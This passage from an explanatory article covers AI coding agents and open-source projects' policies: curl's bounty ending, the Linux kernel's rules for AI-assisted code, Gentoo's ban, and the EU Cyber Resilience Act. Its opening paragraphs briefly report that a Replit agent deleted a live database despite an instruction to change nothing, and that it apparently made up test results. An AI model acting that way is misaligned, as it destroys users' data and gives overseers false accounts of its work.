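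A rollback can also destroy evidence. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback also discards the agent's conversation. A developer who wants to find out what happened should save the logs before rolling back, in a place the agent can't change. They should also remove any passwords from the saved logs, since the attack on Cursor began with credentials in stored agent sessions.

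Tests can show whether the program works in the situations they cover, without any explanation from the model. The developer has to run them separately and read the actual results, because an agent may make up test results, as Lemkin said his did. Tests are much less useful for a command like the one that deleted his data, because an agent can empty a database just after the program passes all its tests.

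A reviewer can catch a destructive command before it runs if they understand what it will do. But the reviewer may have let the agent write the whole program, and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who did this scored 39% on the quiz. It therefore makes sense for developers to write some of the code themselves, especially where a mistake would be hard to undo, and to ask questions about the rest until they could fix it without help.

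Together these measures can prevent or repair most of the damage from a case like Lemkin's, but they don't show how often a model will make the same mistake. Estimating that requires repeated tests, which the provider is in the best position to run. In the meantime, people whose data an agent deletes can still get a useful explanation. Here, Replit kept test and live data in the same database, the agent had permission to delete it, and the instruction to change nothing was only text in the agent's context.

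## curl, the Linux kernel and Gentoo: rules for AI-assisted contributions

Many developers send AI-written work to projects that other people run. Maintainers have to check bug reports and code changes that the senders may not have understood or even read. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, responded by ending payments for vulnerability reports. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, accept AI-assisted code if a person takes responsibility for it. Gentoo, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, bans AI-assisted code.

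### Why curl stopped paying for reports

In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer, says it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. He says that more than 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability. By July 2025 the share had fallen to about 5%, according to Slashdot's *Curl Creator Mulls Nixing Bug Bounty Awards To Stop AI Slop* (2025). About 20% of that year's reports were AI slop. The other 75% were neither obvious slop nor real vulnerabilities, so AI was only part of the problem.

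Stenberg tried milder measures first. LWN, a news site about Linux, reports that he added a form asking people whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had. People he banned could open a new account the next day, and public shaming had some effect, but not enough.

In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, bringing the total for the year to 20, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Some described real bugs, but Stenberg's team concluded that none was a vulnerability. curl stopped paying bounties that month. Stenberg did not object to AI itself. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes.

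The reports have since improved. In April 2026 Stenberg wrote that slop had almost disappeared and that the share of reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities was back to about 15% or 16%. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, nearly all written with some help from AI, and he was spending hours a day on them. Ending the payments probably drove some careless reporters away. But models also became much better at finding real flaws around that time, so curl's figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the new rule.

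### How cheap reports use up reviewers' time

Wiles (2026) points out in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* that the effort of contributing to a project used to keep out many bad contributions. A person who had spent a day on a report usually had some reason to believe it. With a model, someone can produce an equally long and confident report in minutes, but the maintainers still have to read it, find the code and try to reproduce the problem.

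Suppose that three maintainers each spend 30 minutes checking a report:

| | Written by hand | Written with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | 480 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time to check | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |

The sender of the handwritten report has done more than five times as much work as the maintainers. With the model, the maintainers do 18 times as much work as the sender. The time they spend for each real vulnerability also depends on how many reports are valid:

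checking time per real vulnerability = 90 minutes / share of valid reports

At curl's earlier share of 15%, this comes to 10 hours. At 5%, it comes to 30.

A bounty can make it worthwhile to send reports that are almost certain to be rejected. If a five-minute report has a 1% chance of earning $1,000, it brings in $10 on average, or $120 an hour. Someone who spends a day on a report with the same odds averages $10 a day. Without the bounty, neither earns money, although some people still want public credit for finding a flaw.

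Better reports don't necessarily reduce the workload. If the maintainers in this example get two reports a week and 5% are valid, they spend three hours a week checking them and confirm one vulnerability in ten weeks. If the number rises to four a week and 15% are valid, they spend six hours a week and confirm six vulnerabilities in ten weeks. Each of the six also needs a fix, a test and a public notice. Users are safer, but the extra work falls on the maintainers, many of whom are unpaid.

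Other projects face the same pressure as curl. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which AI slop affected large projects most, and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. One reviewer of the Linux kernel's memory management code stepped down, saying that AI slop already wasted too much time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

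Contributors can also waste maintainers' time by pasting comments on their code into a chatbot and sending back whatever it produces, as de Icaza (2026) describes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*. Maintainers often put up with a beginner's poor first attempt because the beginner may learn from the review and later help the project, but someone who only passes messages to a model probably learns very little.

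### What the kernel requires of contributors

The kernel's policy grew out of a maintainers' meeting in late 2025 and took effect with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The current version is a short page in the kernel's documentation, *AI Coding Assistants*.

Every change to the Linux kernel needs a "Signed-off-by" line from a person. The line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the person has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. An AI agent must not add the line. The person who submits the change has to review all the AI-generated code, make sure its licensing is compatible with GPL version 2, and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

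This is mainly a responsibility towards other developers. The GPL disclaims any warranty, so a user whose computer crashes will rarely have a claim against the person who signed. But maintainers may stop accepting work from a contributor who can't explain or repair the code.

The kernel's rules require more of an agent that looks for bugs. For any nontrivial bug, the agent must try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug. It must also write a fix, test it and state anything it couldn't do. The agent may not send anything itself, so a person decides whether to send the result.

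These steps return some of the work to the sender. If a reproducer takes ten minutes to run and fails, the maintainers in the example can drop the report without spending the other 80 minutes. They don't need to know whether a model wrote the report, so nobody gains by hiding that one did. A reproducer can still be misleading, for instance if it calls a function in a way that no real program would, so some reports with working reproducers will need a full check.

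### Whether disclosure helps reviewers

Until October 2026, kernel contributors who used AI also had to add an "Assisted-by" tag, which originally named the model. On the kernel's mailing list, Corbet (2026), who maintains its documentation, recalled that naming the model was meant to help developers find code that might be affected if a court ruled against a particular model, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain type of security flaw. Corbet was not sure this information would ever prove useful for either purpose.

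Only about 10% of the 18,533 changes made during most of the work on Linux 7.3 had the tag, although developers believe that AI use is much more common, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others ignored it. Corbet's patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) mentions that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before accepting changes. The patch replaced the model's name in the tag with "LLM", because naming models gave their makers free advertising.

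The maintainers agreed to drop the tag at a meeting in Prague on 8 October, and the current documentation no longer includes it. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstates the change in its headline. Under the kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, which Linuxiac says remain unchanged, contributors should still state which tools they used, which parts were affected and how they tested the result. If most of the code came from a few prompts, they should include the prompts. This information now belongs mainly in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes.

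A cover letter can help reviewers, but unlike the tag, it isn't attached to each change in the code's permanent history. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, says it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused a defect. That is a real loss, but because most people left the tag out, searching for it would also have been misleading. For new code, the shorter tag had already stopped serving either of the purposes Corbet recalled, because both depended on knowing the model.

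Kernel developers disagree about how much disclosure helps. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), one of the most senior maintainers, wrote in July that the tag was already useful for many changes in his area, but he later supported removing it. Chehab (2026) cared only that a patch met his review criteria, and found bad AI-written patches easy to recognise from their descriptions.

A yes-or-no disclosure of AI use becomes less informative as more people use AI. De Icaza estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests he receives, so a tag marking AI use would hardly help him decide which to review carefully. A description of how the contributor used the model is more useful. For example, if the model wrote both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding may affect both, so a reviewer has good reason to write an independent test.

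No project can reliably enforce disclosure. Babka (2026), who works on the kernel's memory management, pointed out that contributors can deny using AI and that there is never definite proof. curl's form failed for the same reason. The kernel's guidelines still have some effect because a maintainer can reject a change that its author can't explain, whatever the author says about using AI.

The kernel's developers also use AI to review code. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that they run several leading models on each patch to filter out false findings, and have a budget for using Meta's models. This may save reviewers time, but someone still has to decide which remaining comments are right.

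### Gentoo's ban and its reasons

On 14 April 2024 Gentoo's elected council banned any contribution created with the help of AI tools that process natural language, which includes every language model. It gave three groups of reasons:

- **Copyright.** The law on AI output was unsettled, and the council did not want Gentoo to distribute code that might infringe someone's rights.
- **Quality.** Models produce plausible nonsense. Careful people can use them well, but the project can't rely on every contributor to be careful.
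- **Ethics.** Companies train models on other people's work without permission, and their data centres use large amounts of energy and water. The council also mentioned harm to workers, worse customer service, spam and fraud.

The ban was still in force in early 2026, when Gentoo was starting to move contributions from GitHub to Codeberg, a non-profit host, largely because GitHub kept promoting Copilot. The council can reconsider the ban if someone shows that a particular tool raises none of these concerns, so contributors should check the current policy before they start.

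The quality argument is weaker than it was in 2024. De Icaza writes that AI-written fixes used to be plainly wrong or superficial and now mostly come close to the right solution. This is one maintainer's impression, but curl's recovery supports it. The copyright concern has weakened less, because courts have still not settled how far a model's output can infringe. However, the ban covers only contributions to Gentoo itself, such as build scripts and documentation. Gentoo also distributes the Linux kernel, so its users run AI-assisted code anyway.

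The ban can't save much energy. Even the engineer who worked with Claude Code for ten weeks probably used only tens of kilowatt-hours, and most volunteers would use far less for an occasional build script. The ethical objection makes more sense as a refusal to take part in something the members consider wrong, which they can reasonably do without expecting to reduce the industry's total energy use.

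### What a ban keeps out

Violations of a ban are as hard to prove as violations of a disclosure rule, so a ban mostly stops honest people. It still has some value, because a maintainer can close a suspicious contribution by pointing to the rule instead of explaining every mistake. But maintainers will sometimes be wrong, and someone who wrote stiff or repetitive text by hand has no way to prove they wrote it themselves.

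A ban keeps out some good work. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, says that AI fixes drove most of the progress in a recent kernel version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. In one part of the kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports. A strict ban also affects people who only want help with their English. De Icaza, a Mexican who writes in English, had an AI tool correct his article. Gentoo's rule makes no exception for documentation corrected this way, while the kernel's guidelines exempt spelling and grammar fixes.

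A ban can also divide a project. In *The Horrors Persist but So Do I… For now*, Skarman (2026) describes pushing through a no-AI policy at Surfer, which he had maintained for years with his former PhD supervisor. The dispute damaged their relationship, and Skarman expects it to lead to a fork, a separate version of the project under other maintainers.

The best argument for a ban in a small volunteer project is that the volunteers have very little time for review and can choose how to spend it. They may lose some good contributions, but they avoid long arguments about bad ones. The kernel has many paid developers and outside money for AI review, so it can examine contributions more closely. Nobody seems to have measured how much good work Gentoo has lost because of its ban.

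The argument for the kernel's approach is that reviewers need someone who understands the code and will fix it later, and a person who used AI may do both. Torvalds argues that banning AI to test people's competence makes no more sense than banning text editors. His own experience shows why review matters. In October he posted changes that Claude Code had written under his direction, and reviewers found a race condition, an error that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order.

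The kernel's approach may be hard on newcomers, though. LPAR quotes LWN's account of the Prague meeting, where Torvalds described having an AI tool clean up his code for a couple of hours after each session. A free account doesn't allow that much use. When someone asked whether this would shut out bright new developers, he replied that the project wants serious developers with access to enough resources. A student who understands the code but can't pay for the tools might reasonably object.

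curl's rule is the easiest to enforce, because the project controls its own payments and doesn't have to guess who used AI. It also leaves good AI-assisted reports welcome. The drawback is that skilled researchers who need to earn money may look for flaws elsewhere. The rise in good reports suggests that this has not hurt curl much so far, but a less famous project might attract fewer people without paying them.

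### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

None of these rules gives users a legal claim when faulty code harms them. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act places legal duties on manufacturers, defined as companies that develop a product, or have it developed, and sell it under their own name. The act covers most software and connected devices on the EU market.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
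| 10 December 2024 | The Act entered into force, with its duties to follow later |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess whether products comply |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties |

Since September, a manufacturer that learns of an attack on a vulnerability in its product has had 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. These deadlines also apply to products that were already on sale.

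From December 2027, manufacturers must also assess a product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and normally provide security updates for at least five years. They must take proper care when choosing components, including open-source ones. For the most serious breaches, they risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component will have to report it to the maintainers and share any fix it has written. A project like curl could benefit, since a tested fix saves its maintainers work. But if companies forward unchecked results from AI scans, maintainers will get more of the reports they are already struggling with.

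The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards. These are organisations, such as foundations, that support the development of open-source software for commercial use over a long period without being its manufacturer. A steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. Stewards face no fines under the Act. The article on stewards is not among the parts that took effect early, so on a plain reading their duties begin in December 2027.

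The Act places no duties on a volunteer who contributes code to someone else's project, or on a maintainer who publishes software without any commercial activity. But a maintainer who sells the software may count as a manufacturer.

### Whether AI authorship changes who is responsible

The Act's duties don't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the code. Suppose a company sells a home router that contains the Linux kernel, curl and a settings page written by an AI agent. The company is the manufacturer of the whole product, so if attackers exploit a flaw in the settings page, it has to report the flaw and provide a fix. It can't pass these duties to the model's provider, though a contract might let it recover some of its costs.

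The same applies to a kernel flaw introduced by an AI-assisted change. The person who signed the change answers to the other kernel developers, while the manufacturer answers to the authorities for the router. This fits the ACM's principle that people remain responsible for harm their work causes, and that principle also applies to developers outside the EU.

AI agents often copy insecure patterns from nearby code, so a manufacturer that uses agents should include this in its risk assessment and test for it. Internal records of which code an agent wrote would help, although the Act doesn't require manufacturers to label that code.

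The Act also doesn't require manufacturers to pay for the open-source code they use, but they could still give maintainers money or have their own engineers check reports. A few hours of an engineer's time each week would cover all the checking in the example above, and would be a small expense for a company that ships curl in millions of devices.
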